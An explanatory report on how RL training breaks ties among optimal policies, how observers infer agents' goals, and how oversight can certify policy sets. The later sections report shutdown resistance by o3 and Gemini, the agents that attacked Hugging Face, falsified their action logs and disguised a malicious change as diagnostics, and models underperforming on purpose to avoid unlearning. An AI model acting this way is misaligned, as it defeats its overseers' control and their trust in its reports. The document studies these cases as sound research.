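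Some training methods reach this limit without a penalty. Natural policy gradient measures the size of an update by how much it changes the action probabilities in the states the agent visits. Müller and Cayci analyse an idealised version that takes infinitely small steps. After training for time $t$, its policy is exactly the optimal one for a temperature of $1/t$ with the starting policy as the reference. If the starting policy is uniform, training approaches the optimal policy with the most entropy (randomness) over the whole course of action.

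Real training takes steps of finite size, so its policy could in principle keep drifting among equally optimal policies even after its score had converged. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, rule this out for a family of methods that includes natural policy gradient, in finite tasks with exact Q-values and a constant step size. They prove that natural policy gradient settles on one optimal policy, which takes every optimal action with positive probability, but they don't determine those probabilities. Hu, Ji and Telgarsky (2021), in *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies*, found that a simple actor-critic method also favours high-entropy optimal policies without being designed to.

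### Using two temperatures

Jhaveri and colleagues propose the temperature decoupling gambit to stop later choices from influencing earlier ties. It computes the Q-values at a temperature $\sigma$ much lower than $\tau$, such as $\sigma = \tau^2$, then applies the softmax formula at temperature $\tau$. The ratio $\sigma/\tau$ must go to zero as $\tau$ does.

For the robot, the rooms now differ in value by about $\sigma\log 3$. Dividing this difference by $\tau$ gives $\tau\log 3$, which goes to zero as the temperature falls, so the robot ends up taking each door half the time.

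| Temperature $\tau$ | Chance of a wrong exit in the left room | Chance of the right door, one temperature | Chance of the right door, two temperatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 70% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 75% | 55% |
| 0.1 | 0.009% | 75% | 53% |
| 0.01 | practically 0 | 75% | 50% |

In general, the decoupled limit removes the non-optimal actions from the reference policy in each state and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. With a uniform reference, the grid agent chooses between tied actions with equal probability, so its 20 paths are no longer equally likely.

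The two limits can differ much more than this. Jhaveri and colleagues tested both schemes on a task with three states. With one temperature, the learned policy came to take only one of two tied actions in the first state, whereas with two temperatures it took both equally often.

They argue that decoupling gives designers better control over actions they want the agent to avoid. Suppose the designer dislikes the right door and uses a reference that takes it only 10% of the time. The decoupled limit also takes it 10% of the time, but the ordinary limit takes it 25% of the time, because the three exits triple its odds. If the agent faced the same kind of choice at every later step, with three optimal actions on the right and one on the left, a discount factor of 0.9 would multiply the odds by $3^9 = 19{,}683$. The ordinary limit would then take the disliked door 99.95% of the time. Removing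 the door from the reference would avoid this, but the robot could then never use it, even when no other door led to the prize.

In *Homotopic Policy Mirror Descent*, Li, Zhao and Lan (2022) had already reached the policy that mixes all the optimal actions equally, though only in finite tasks, by reducing the penalty on a schedule during training. They call it the maximum-entropy optimal policy, which can be confusing because Müller and Cayci use nearly the same name for the limit that counts entropy over the whole course of action. The robot takes the right door half of the time under Li, Zhao and Lan's policy and three quarters of the time under Müller and Cayci's.

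### The costs of a unique optimum

At any positive temperature the agent makes some mistakes. Müller and Cayci prove that the resulting loss shrinks roughly like $e^{-\Delta/\tau}$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between a best action and a non-optimal one. The loss shrinks quickly when $\Delta$ is large, as in the table above, where it is 1, but in the grid with the surcharge $\Delta$ is only 0.01. If the temperature is too high, the agent treats such near-ties almost as ties. With a uniform reference and one temperature, it passes through the surcharged cell on 58% of its trips at $\tau = 0.1$, compared with 60% if there were no surcharge. It still does so on 36% of trips at $\tau = 0.01$, and the temperature must fall to about 0.001 before it almost never does.

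A very low temperature causes a different problem, because the penalty that makes the optimum unique becomes tiny. At $\tau = 0.01$, a robot that takes the doors equally often has a penalised score only about 0.0014 below the best possible. This is nearly a tie, and noise in training may hide the difference. Errors in the Q-values also matter more, since the softmax formula divides them by the temperature. An error of 0.01 at $\tau = 0.01$ changes the odds between two actions by a factor of $e$, about 2.7. Decoupling helps because it divides the errors by the higher of the two temperatures, but Jhaveri and colleagues found that rounding errors can still affect it. Their theorem also doesn't establish how low the temperatures must be to get within a given distance of the limit.

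The guarantees are weaker when actions vary continuously. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 only for exactly 0.5. A uniform reference picks 0.5 with probability zero, so the penalised agent never earns the reward at any temperature. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore aim for the best result available to policies that stay within the reference's range. To prove convergence, they also assume the reference gives the best actions at least some fixed probability in every state. It is not known in general whether the ordinary, single-temperature policy has a limit in continuous tasks.

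Neural networks add approximation errors that these theorems don't cover. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, warn that the shortcuts in one popular entropy-regularised method could lead it to a bad solution or stop it from converging.

In practice, language model training can fall far short of the ideal. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when the reward is 1 for any correct answer and there is no penalty for departing from the original model, every way of distributing probability among the correct answers is equally optimal. Adding that penalty should make only one policy optimal. If the original model gave one correct answer 6% of the time and another 2%, the softmax formula keeps their ratio at three to one at every temperature.

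Penalised training often concentrates on a few answers instead of reaching the ideal distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with very simple models that choose each symbol based only on the previous one. Such models can't represent the ideal distribution exactly. For all eight starting models, training made nearly every output valid but much less varied. It ended far from the ideal distribution, although other models of the same kind came closer.

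*ARMOR* (2026) attributes a similar loss of variety in larger models to the form of the penalty, which punishes answers that the reference would rarely give but does little to stop the model from dropping answers that the reference would give. For example, if the reference has ten equally likely correct answers, the penalty for a model that gives only one of them is just $\tau\log 10$ higher than for a model that gives all ten, or 0.0023 at $\tau = 0.001$. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes instead dividing the reward by the current probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes receive less reward and variety no longer depends on the penalty alone.

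### What a unique policy tells an explainer

If training reaches the decoupled limit, anyone who knows the reference and the best actions can write down the whole policy without knowing the random seed, the order of the action list or when training stopped. They can also work out how much the returns vary. In another example from Jhaveri and colleagues, one action always returns 2 and a tied one returns 0 or 4 with equal probability. With a uniform reference, the agent takes each action half the time, so its return is 0, 2 or 4 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4.

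The ordinary limit is harder to interpret. The robot takes the right door on three trips out of four, even though the prize is the same behind both doors, because the designer's penalty is smaller when it acts like the reference. A different reference would have produced different odds. An observer might wrongly conclude that the robot prefers what lies behind the right door, so an explanation of its choice has to include the regulariser as well as the reward.

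Neither limit explains the choice of route on a single trip. If the courier takes the bridge on half of its trips, its policy explains that proportion, but only the random number generator explains why it took the bridge today.

One clear advantage of randomising is that it reveals ties that a deterministic agent's behaviour does not show. If the courier follows the decoupled limit with a uniform reference, both roads soon appear in the record, and in the grid all nine ties become visible to anyone who sees the agent in every cell. Skalse and colleagues call this behaviour maximally supportive. At a positive temperature, however, a near-tie looks much like a tie, and an optimal action that the reference takes 1% of the time may not appear for a hundred trips.

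Different internal mechanisms can still produce the same unique policy. The penalty also has a limit, in that it applies only in states the agent visits during training. Adding it to the CoinRun agent's training would not have determined where the agent went once the coin was moved, because no training level had the coin anywhere else.

### Ranking tied policies by a second goal

A designer can instead break ties with a second goal that somebody cares about. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines this for any number of rewards, ranked by importance. The method first keeps the policies whose expected return on the most important reward is within a tolerance $\epsilon_1$ of the best. Of these, it keeps the ones within $\epsilon_2$ of the best on the next reward, and so on. The ordinary limit of entropy regularisation has this form, with closeness to the reference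 as its second goal.

If the tunnel takes less fuel than the bridge and the courier's second goal is to save fuel, only the tunnel is optimal. "It uses less fuel" then answers "why the tunnel and not the bridge?" better than any explanation based on a uniform reference could.

Unlike the KL penalty, a second goal doesn't guarantee a unique policy. If the grid agent's second goal is to avoid the four middle cells, two of the 20 shortest paths remain, one along the top and right edges and the other along the left and bottom edges. Both moves from the starting corner are therefore still optimal. The designer could add a third goal, or use a KL penalty to break any remaining ties.

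The tolerance can also change the explanation. With the surcharge in place and a tolerance of 0.01, an agent whose second goal is to visit the surcharged cell would go through it and do slightly worse on the first goal. It would then be misleading to say that the agent used the second goal only to break a tie.

Training for two goals is simple in a small task with known values. The program finds the best actions for the first goal, removes the others and solves the task again for the second. When the values are learned, tied actions almost never have exactly equal estimates, so the program needs a tolerance in each state. The small losses this allows can add up over many steps, as they did for the agent that kept eating cake. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) describe the few earlier learning methods as heuristics without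 theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation does not apply to them, and note that they can fail even to reach the goal state. They propose several fixes and a new method that adjusts the policy directly.

The designer's intention to save fuel therefore doesn't prove that the trained courier takes the tunnel to save fuel, since training could also have settled on that route by chance.

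## What evidence can separate explanations that fit the same behaviour?

To find out whether the robot courier takes the tunnel to save fuel, an observer could make the tunnel use more fuel than the other road and see whether the courier still takes it. When nobody can run such a test, for instance because the new situation would be dangerous, the observer has to predict what the agent would do from what it has done before. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out how far such predictions can go.

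### Two models of the same patients

The assumptions favour the observer, who knows what the agent is trying to maximise. The agent always takes the action it expects to be best, and it is right about the effects of its actions in the environment where it learned. But the observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. Those beliefs determine what the agent expects when conditions change.

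Bellot and colleagues call an agent "weakly predictable" in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action under every world model that fits the data. The agent is "strongly predictable" if the observer can rule out all actions but one. With only two actions, the two definitions are equivalent.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, to help as many patients as possible recover. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can observe a patient's type, only their blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each type under two possible world models.

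| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Without the drug (both models) | With the drug (model 1) | With the drug (model 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | poor | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | good | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 5 | poor | neither | B only | A only |
| **Recover on A** | | **40%** | **20%** | **80%** |
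| **Recover on B** | | **60%** | **80%** | **40%** |

Both models fit all the observations. But with the drug, an AI using the first model will prescribe B, and one using the second will prescribe A. The models disagree only about types 2, 3 and 5, the 60% of patients whose blood pressure is naturally poor. Nobody has seen how those patients respond to treatment when their blood pressure is good.

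The other 40% already have good blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them. Recoveries in this group are certain to make up 20% of all patients on A and 40% on B. The remaining 60% might all recover or all fail to, so the AI could expect A to cure anywhere from 20% to 80% of patients, and B anywhere from 40% to 100%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

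An observer can rule out a treatment when its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. Suppose 90% of patients had naturally good blood pressure, and the guaranteed recovery rates were 40% on A and 70% on B. The other 10% of patients could raise A's rate to at most 50%, while B's would be at least 70%, so the AI would not choose A. Bellot and colleagues prove that when neither treatment can be ruled out this way, each is favoured by some world model that fits the data. An agent is therefore easier to predict in conditions that were already common where it learned.

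Data from a second environment can help separate the explanations. Suppose the new patients will all have good blood pressure and eat a hospital diet. If 20% of the original patients had both, the other 80% are unknown. In a hospital that already serves everyone this diet, perhaps 40% have both, which leaves 60% unknown. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, the observer can't rule out anything.

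The limit also depends heavily on the assumption that the observer knows the AI's objective. In the original example, B could be worse than A by at most 40 percentage points. Suppose the AI instead pursues its own notion of health, and the observer knows only that this notion counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy. The guaranteed limit then rises to 64 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's notion relates to recovery, the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out.

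### What the agent believes about harm and fairness

Even in the environment where an agent learned, its behaviour doesn't reveal all of its beliefs. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes that its decisions are fair, in the sense that the same people would have fared equally well as members of another group. Suppose 70% of one group do well under some decision. The AI might believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well as members of the other group, so the difference could be anything from 70 percentage points worse to 30 points better. Whatever the AI does, this range includes zero and is 100 points wide, so behaviour alone can't establish that the AI considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them roughly fair.

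Behaviour reveals a little more about harm. On the definition used here, B harms a patient who would have recovered on A but doesn't recover on B. Leaving blood pressure aside, 40% of the original patients recover on A and 60% on B. The AI might believe that B harms nobody, because everyone who recovers on A would also recover on B, or that B harms 40% of patients, because the two groups don't overlap. The data exclude any higher figure.

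### Choosing environments that separate goals

An observer who can choose where to test the agent can learn much more. Suppose a courier always takes a tunnel that is quicker and uses less fuel than the bridge. The observer thinks the courier is trying either to arrive quickly or to save fuel. If roadworks make the tunnel slower than the bridge, but it still uses less fuel, a courier trying to arrive quickly would take the bridge, while one trying to save fuel would stay with the tunnel.

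| Explanation | Original roads | Tunnel slower | Tunnel uses more fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to arrive quickly | tunnel | bridge | tunnel |
| Wants to save fuel | tunnel | tunnel | bridge |
| Takes the tunnel out of habit | tunnel | tunnel | tunnel |

If the observer is right that one of the first two explanations is true, the courier's route during the roadworks shows which one. If habit is also possible, two explanations fit a courier that keeps using the tunnel during the roadworks, so the observer also needs the test in the last column. Both tests work only if the courier knows about the change and can act on it.

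Changing the environment can also reveal how much an agent values each outcome. In the earlier example of late deliveries, the courier's behaviour showed that driving through the tunnel was worth 2 on average when 10% of trips were late. It didn't show the separate rewards for arriving on time, $x$, and arriving late, $y$. Now suppose the observer also tests the courier in a city where half of trips are late, and finds that the tunnel is worth −2 there. This gives two equations:

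$$0.9x + 0.1y = 2, \qquad 0.5x + 0.5y = -2$$

The only solution is $x = 3$ and $y = -7$. The observer can check this answer in a third city, where 20% of trips are late. The tunnel should be worth $0.8 \times 3 - 0.2 \times 7 = 1$ there. If the courier treats it as worth much more or less, one of the observer's assumptions is wrong.

Tests in new environments can't settle every case that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. These tests can quickly rule out the explanation that an agent follows a fixed list of moves, but they can't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises the negative of that reward, because the two behave alike in every environment.

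*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits Amin and Singh (2016) with showing that experiments that vary an agent's environment can in principle identify its goal. The result assumes that the agent maximises its reward perfectly, carries its goal over perfectly to new environments and can see everything relevant, and that the observer can design the environments. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

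### Why did language models resist shutdown?

In 2025, researchers disagreed about how to interpret an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI. Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown. It might have done so to survive, or because the user had asked it to finish the problems, which it couldn't do if the machine shut down.

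Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers changed the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing it takes priority over everything else | 100% |
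| The same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the problems are finished | 100% |

The 7% doesn't mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The researchers counted anything except asking for the next problem as a failure to comply, including trying to save its work or submit its answers early. With clear priorities, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model, o4-mini, also complied in all 500 runs of each version. (No failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and no failures in 500 with up to 0.6%.)

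These results are good evidence against some explanations, but not all of them:

| Explanation | Unclear priorities | Clear priorities | Shutdown after the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to survive above all | resists | resists | resists |
| Wants to finish the task above all | resists | resists | complies |
| Wants to finish the task, but puts clear instructions first | resists | complies | complies |
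| Can't tell which instruction matters more | may resist | complies | complies |

Google DeepMind favours the last explanation. The model's written reasoning gives it some support and suggests another possibility. When the user had not told the model in advance to allow a shutdown, its reasoning in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. When the user had given that instruction, the model failed to comply less often, but 89% of the failures included this speculation.

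In the comments on the post, a critic argued for something closer to the third explanation, that the model recognises that staying on would help it finish but doesn't find this reason strong enough to override an explicit instruction. One of the post's researchers replied that reasoning about a particular task is different from a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of such a tendency. The critic answered that this task-based reasoning is itself the concern, because staying on helps with almost any task.

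The experiment can't separate these two accounts, because both predict compliance whenever the priorities are clear. They have different practical consequences, though. Better instructions would remove most of the problem if the models were merely confused, but if the models tend to protect their ability to finish tasks, developers would have to foresee every conflict between a task and something the developers care about more.

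Palisade's researchers replied that they had never attributed the resistance to a survival drive, and agreed that the models resisted largely to complete their task. They also said that some of the models they tested still resisted despite the instruction that gave shutdown priority. Their original post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), reports that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording.

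Palisade's researchers also argued that, with enough searching, people can find a prompt that removes almost any behaviour, and perhaps one that produces it. A single example therefore means little unless readers know how much searching it took. Palisade says it found shutdown resistance on about its second attempt. A later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed widely, and they were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. A strong, stable wish to survive would not by itself explain why the instruction's position mattered.

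### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

Investigators have less control over the conditions of a real incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), OpenAI first said that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test.

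Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI. They studied about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

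Either motive could lead an agent to search Hugging Face's private data. METR's account is more convincing given what the agents already knew and believed. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes that the test required as proof of success. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had obtained the codes in the intended way, and many were confident that their task had no legitimate solution. Those agents had little to gain from searching for solutions, but details of the scorer might help them fool it.

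OpenAI's version of the test included no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. An observer who assumed the agents knew this would have found their behaviour baffling. To infer their goal correctly, the observer first had to discover their false belief.

METR had an AI model look for motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. An agent could have several motives:

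| Motive | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts at the test | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software they were being tested on | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents had both of the leading motives, so this count can't show which mattered more. The AI model also judged each agent's main motive. It judged that about 60% mainly wanted to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. METR cautions that the two motives are hard to separate, because an agent might want those records for what they reveal about the scorer.

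The researchers had no time to check these classifications carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. Agents that joined during the busiest hour may also have had different motives from those that began the attack.

A rerun would have been better evidence. If the agents had received a full description of a scorer that did check their methods, those seeking information about the scorer would have had less reason to attack Hugging Face, while those seeking solutions would have had just as much. METR couldn't do any such rerun because OpenAI had deactivated the model behind about 95% of the agents.

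Confusion about the instructions is a weaker explanation here than in the shutdown experiment. In the sample of records METR checked for this, agents often acknowledged they were doing something unintended, and METR found none that had concluded the attack was part of the task. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

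Some agents also risked their own runs, or ended them early, to gather information for the others. Such a sacrifice is much stronger evidence that an agent cares about the group as well as its own score if the agent still expects to pass. Several of these agents believed that they had already lost their chance of passing, and one reasoned that its "own utility" was "maybe already near zero". An agent that cared only about its own score would then be indifferent between helping and not helping, so a slight tendency to follow requests could be enough to make it help. One OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might have produced such a tendency.

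### Can we trust a model's stated reasons?

METR's account relies heavily on what the agents wrote while reasoning. Many of them tried to falsify the records of their actions to fool the scorer but showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, which is some evidence that they weren't writing it for an audience. But sincere reasoning can still leave out what caused a decision.

Aditya and Gerson, in *Why did my model do that?* (2026), compared a model's stated reasons with the effects of changing its situation. They asked Kimi K2.5 to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The files it was given showed that the company's main client used its product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, the model disclosed this in the email without being asked. When Aditya and Gerson replaced the surveillance details with harmless content, the model never made such a disclosure.

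The model gave many reasons at once, including ethics, the law and the investors' interests. Removing the ethical content lowered the disclosure rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. But ethics was not the reason the model cited most often, so counting its stated reasons would have given the wrong ranking.

The model also disclosed the surveillance more often in emails to the company's board (88%) than in those to a reporter (29%) or a regulator (23%). If its only goal had been to stop the abuse, one might expect it to tell the regulator at least as often as the board. Aditya and Gerson infer that the recipient's financial stake in the company also influenced the model.

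Changing one thing at a time can miss a cause when an action has several. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference by itself. After the researchers removed several other reasons for concern, the same change lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. If either of two reasons is enough to produce an action, removing one may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it played no part.

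### When is a wrong answer a deception?

Deception is particularly hard to identify because whether a statement or action is deceptive depends on what the model believed and intended. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (Gerson and Aditya, 2026) describes a test in which models read that if they scored above 50% in arithmetic, the developers would not deploy them and would make them unlearn their skills. DeepSeek R1 could score nearly 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. Gerson and Aditya initially counted all of those runs as deception.

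R1's reasoning suggested that it was often trying to follow the instructions. They said that the developers wanted to find out whether they could deploy the model, and R1 often concluded that the developers wanted a low score. After the researchers revised the instructions, the rate of low scores fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to 0% for o3. A deception detector trained on the original runs would have learned largely to recognise attempts to follow confusing instructions.

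The revision doesn't prove that confusion was the whole cause, because it did more than remove a misleading sentence. It also lengthened the document and moved the warning about high scores to a less prominent place, where a model that did want to avoid unlearning might have paid less attention to it. A commenter on *Why did my model do that?* disputed that confusion fully explained o3's behaviour, and one of its authors conceded that they had stated the conclusion too strongly. They had been less sure about o3 from the start because they couldn't see its full reasoning.

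METR met the same difficulty with a much more suspicious act. One of the attacking agents labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics. An AI reviewer didn't clearly identify this as deceptive. A second AI review suggested that the first might have made the act sound *too* concerning, because the other agents had approved it. METR's researchers considered it plainly deceptive. An automated count of deceptive acts would have depended on which reviewer did the counting.

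### Looking for a goal inside the model

Researchers can also look for goals in a model's internal activity. Arghal and colleagues combined this approach with behavioural tests of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete map of a grid with walls and had to reach a marked square one step at a time. Its moves became less accurate as the grids grew larger and the walls denser. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This counts against explaining the model's behaviour by simple habits, such as always moving right.

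The researchers then placed a key in the grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In another grid, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. The goal of reaching the marked square can't explain a preference between two equally short paths, so the key may have broken the tie.

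Arghal and colleagues examined the model's internal activity using probes, which are small models trained to extract a particular piece of information from that activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans for several moves ahead. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activity contained less information about the overall layout and more about the next move.

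Probes like these can help distinguish a mistaken belief from a different goal. If the model steps away from the marked square, but its internal map places the square in the direction it stepped, it is probably mistaken about where the square is. If the map is correct and the model steps toward a useless key instead, a mistaken belief about the layout can't be the reason.

The probes provide much weaker evidence that the model has the goal at all. The prompt gives the location of the marked square, so any model that read the map properly might represent that location, whether or not reaching it was the model's goal. A probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves. A more direct test would be to change the internal record of the goal's position and check whether the agent heads for the new position. Arghal and colleagues mention earlier research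 of this kind, which found that a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello had an internal representation of the board that played a causal role.

### Are goals partly in the observer's description?

Some researchers doubt that an agent always has a definite goal. An observer could describe the grid agent as trying to reach the marked square, to finish the task or to please the user. All three descriptions fit its moves, and choosing between them seems to depend partly on what the observer wants to explain. Arghal and colleagues cite a related argument by Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) that behavioural measures of goal-directedness are problematic when goals are coarse or underspecified.

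The usual answer is that a description is justified if it predicts new behaviour. Bellot and colleagues attribute this idea to the philosopher Daniel Dennett and illustrate it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. The description is useful even if nothing in the bear's brain resembles that sentence, because it helps us predict what bears will do as the climate changes. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a measure. As Arghal and colleagues describe it, an agent counts as goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has some goal helps predict its behaviour.

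An observer can separate two descriptions of an agent by creating a situation in which they imply different behaviour. For example, "it is trying to please the user" and "it is trying to reach the marked square" imply different behaviour if the user asks the agent to stop halfway. This test can't separate descriptions that imply the same behaviour in every situation, such as maximising a reward and minimising its negative. If there is a real difference between those, the evidence for it has to come from how the agent works inside.

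Prediction also doesn't settle what to call a goal. An observer can predict the grid agent's moves better by assuming that it is trying to reach the marked square and tends to drift toward keys than by assuming only that it is trying to reach the square. But the observer still has some choice about whether to call that drift a second goal or a flaw in pursuing the first.

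## Should oversight examine the learned policy or the whole optimal set?

The tests so far all examine an existing agent. A safety team or regulator deciding whether to approve an agent may want to know more, because the same training could have produced a different agent with the same score.

Suppose a robot courier's round takes it through ten junctions. At each junction it can take either of two equally good roads, and its choice there doesn't affect the others, so it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ optimal deterministic policies. At the seventh junction, one of the roads runs across a school playground, which the reward ignores. Half of the optimal policies (512) send the courier across the playground. The policy it learned may or may not be one of those.

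### One courier or 1,024

The simplest argument for examining only the learned policy is that only this policy will control the courier. If an inspector can establish that the courier always takes the safe road at the seventh junction, the 512 unsafe policies will cause no harm. Training may also never produce them. If the code breaks ties by taking the first road on a list, and the list puts the safe road first, every retrained courier will be safe too.

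An overseer who rejected any agent with an unsafe policy in its optimal set would reject almost every agent. In the four-by-four grid, nearly all the policies with a perfect score from the corner went wrong from some other cell, because the training score constrains behaviour so little. An agent that had learned to take the shortest route from every cell would have the same optimal set, so the overseer would reject it too.

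One reason to examine the whole optimal set is that tests of the learned policy can miss unsafe behaviour. Suppose the courier passes the seventh junction on only one trip in 10,000. A thousand test trips then have less than a 10% chance of including it. The courier's score doesn't show which road it would take there, because both roads earn the same. The company will also probably retrain the courier at some point, and the new policy may take a different road. If training is equally likely to produce either choice, a company that trains five couriers separately has a 97% chance of getting at least one that crosses the playground. If training produces an unsafe courier only one time in a hundred, the chance is 5%.

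How often training produces unsafe couriers matters even to an inspector who cares about only one courier. Suppose a test catches nine unsafe couriers in ten and never fails a safe one. If half of all trained couriers are unsafe, a courier that passes still has a 9% chance of being unsafe. If one in a hundred is unsafe, the chance is 0.1%. This seems to me the best reason to look beyond the learned policy, but the inspector can't get this frequency from the share of unsafe policies in the optimal set.

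### Removing the unsafe half

The designer can also change the optimal set. Adding a penalty of 0.01 for taking the playground road leaves only the 512 safe policies optimal. This loses none of the original reward, because the other road was equally good.

The penalty still has to be large enough to affect training. Under Lee's limit, the courier is guaranteed to choose correctly only if its estimates are off by less than 0.005. If the designer uses entropy regularisation with a temperature of 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the courier will still cross the playground 47.5% of the time. A penalty of 1 would reduce that to about 0.005%.

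A larger penalty doesn't reduce the courier's reward while the safe road is open, but the size of the penalty matters when that road closes. A courier with a penalty of 0.01 will then cross the playground to avoid a detour that reduces its reward by 0.02, whereas one with a penalty of 1 will accept almost any detour. The designer should therefore choose the penalty according to how bad it is to cross the playground, even though a tiny one is enough to break the tie.

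None of this helps if nobody has noticed the playground, or if the courier never reaches the seventh junction in training.

### Certifying every policy in a set

An overseer can sometimes approve a whole set of policies at once. *Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) presents a method for finding a permissive policy, which allows one or more actions in each state. Every policy that stays within the allowed actions must meet a specification, such as a limit on the probability of a crash or on the expected length of a trip. Among the permissive policies that pass, the method selects the one that forbids least. The designer can set a penalty for forbidding each action, so that the method keeps the most useful actions available.

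In one example, a robot moves between four locations, and a second robot may get in its way when it goes east. The first robot must reach its destination in at most five moves on average. Going south then east takes 3.5 moves on average, while going east then south takes up to 5, so the method can allow either first move. It forbids only one action, going north from one of the later locations, and could allow that too if the limit were 16 moves.

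Unlike the result for the taxi experiment's permissive policy, this guarantee covers the worst way of choosing among the allowed actions.

The guarantee depends on a complete model of the environment, with a finite number of states, the actions available in each, and the exact probabilities of what follows each action. If the designer can't assign a probability to something, such as where the second robot will go, the model can treat it as the move of an opponent that may choose the worst outcome. Building such a model is feasible for a robot in a warehouse. Nobody has one that covers everything a language model might encounter on the internet, and the proof doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, such as the playground.

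Dräger and colleagues prove that finding the most permissive policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. But the solver they use finds one acceptable set after another, each allowing more than the last, so an engineer can stop it early and still have a valid guarantee.

Building the set by checking actions one at a time can fail, because individually harmless actions can add up to a harmful policy. Suppose a courier can wait at the depot or leave, and the specification requires it to leave eventually. Waiting once is allowed, but if the courier may always do either, one of the allowed policies is to wait for ever.

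### Why near-optimal sets are harder

With exact ties and discounting, the best actions form a permissive policy without further checks. Near-ties don't combine so neatly.

Suppose that taking the second road instead of the first now loses 0.01 at each of the ten junctions, and the overseer will accept a total loss of up to 0.03. An acceptable policy can then take the second road at up to three junctions, which gives $1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176$ acceptable policies. Each of the 20 roads appears in at least one of these policies, but a courier allowed to take any of them could choose the second road at all ten junctions and lose 0.10.

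To stay within the 0.03 limit whatever the courier does, the overseer can leave the choice open at only three junctions. There are 120 ways to pick the three, and each gives a set of just eight policies. Combining any two of these sets breaks the limit.

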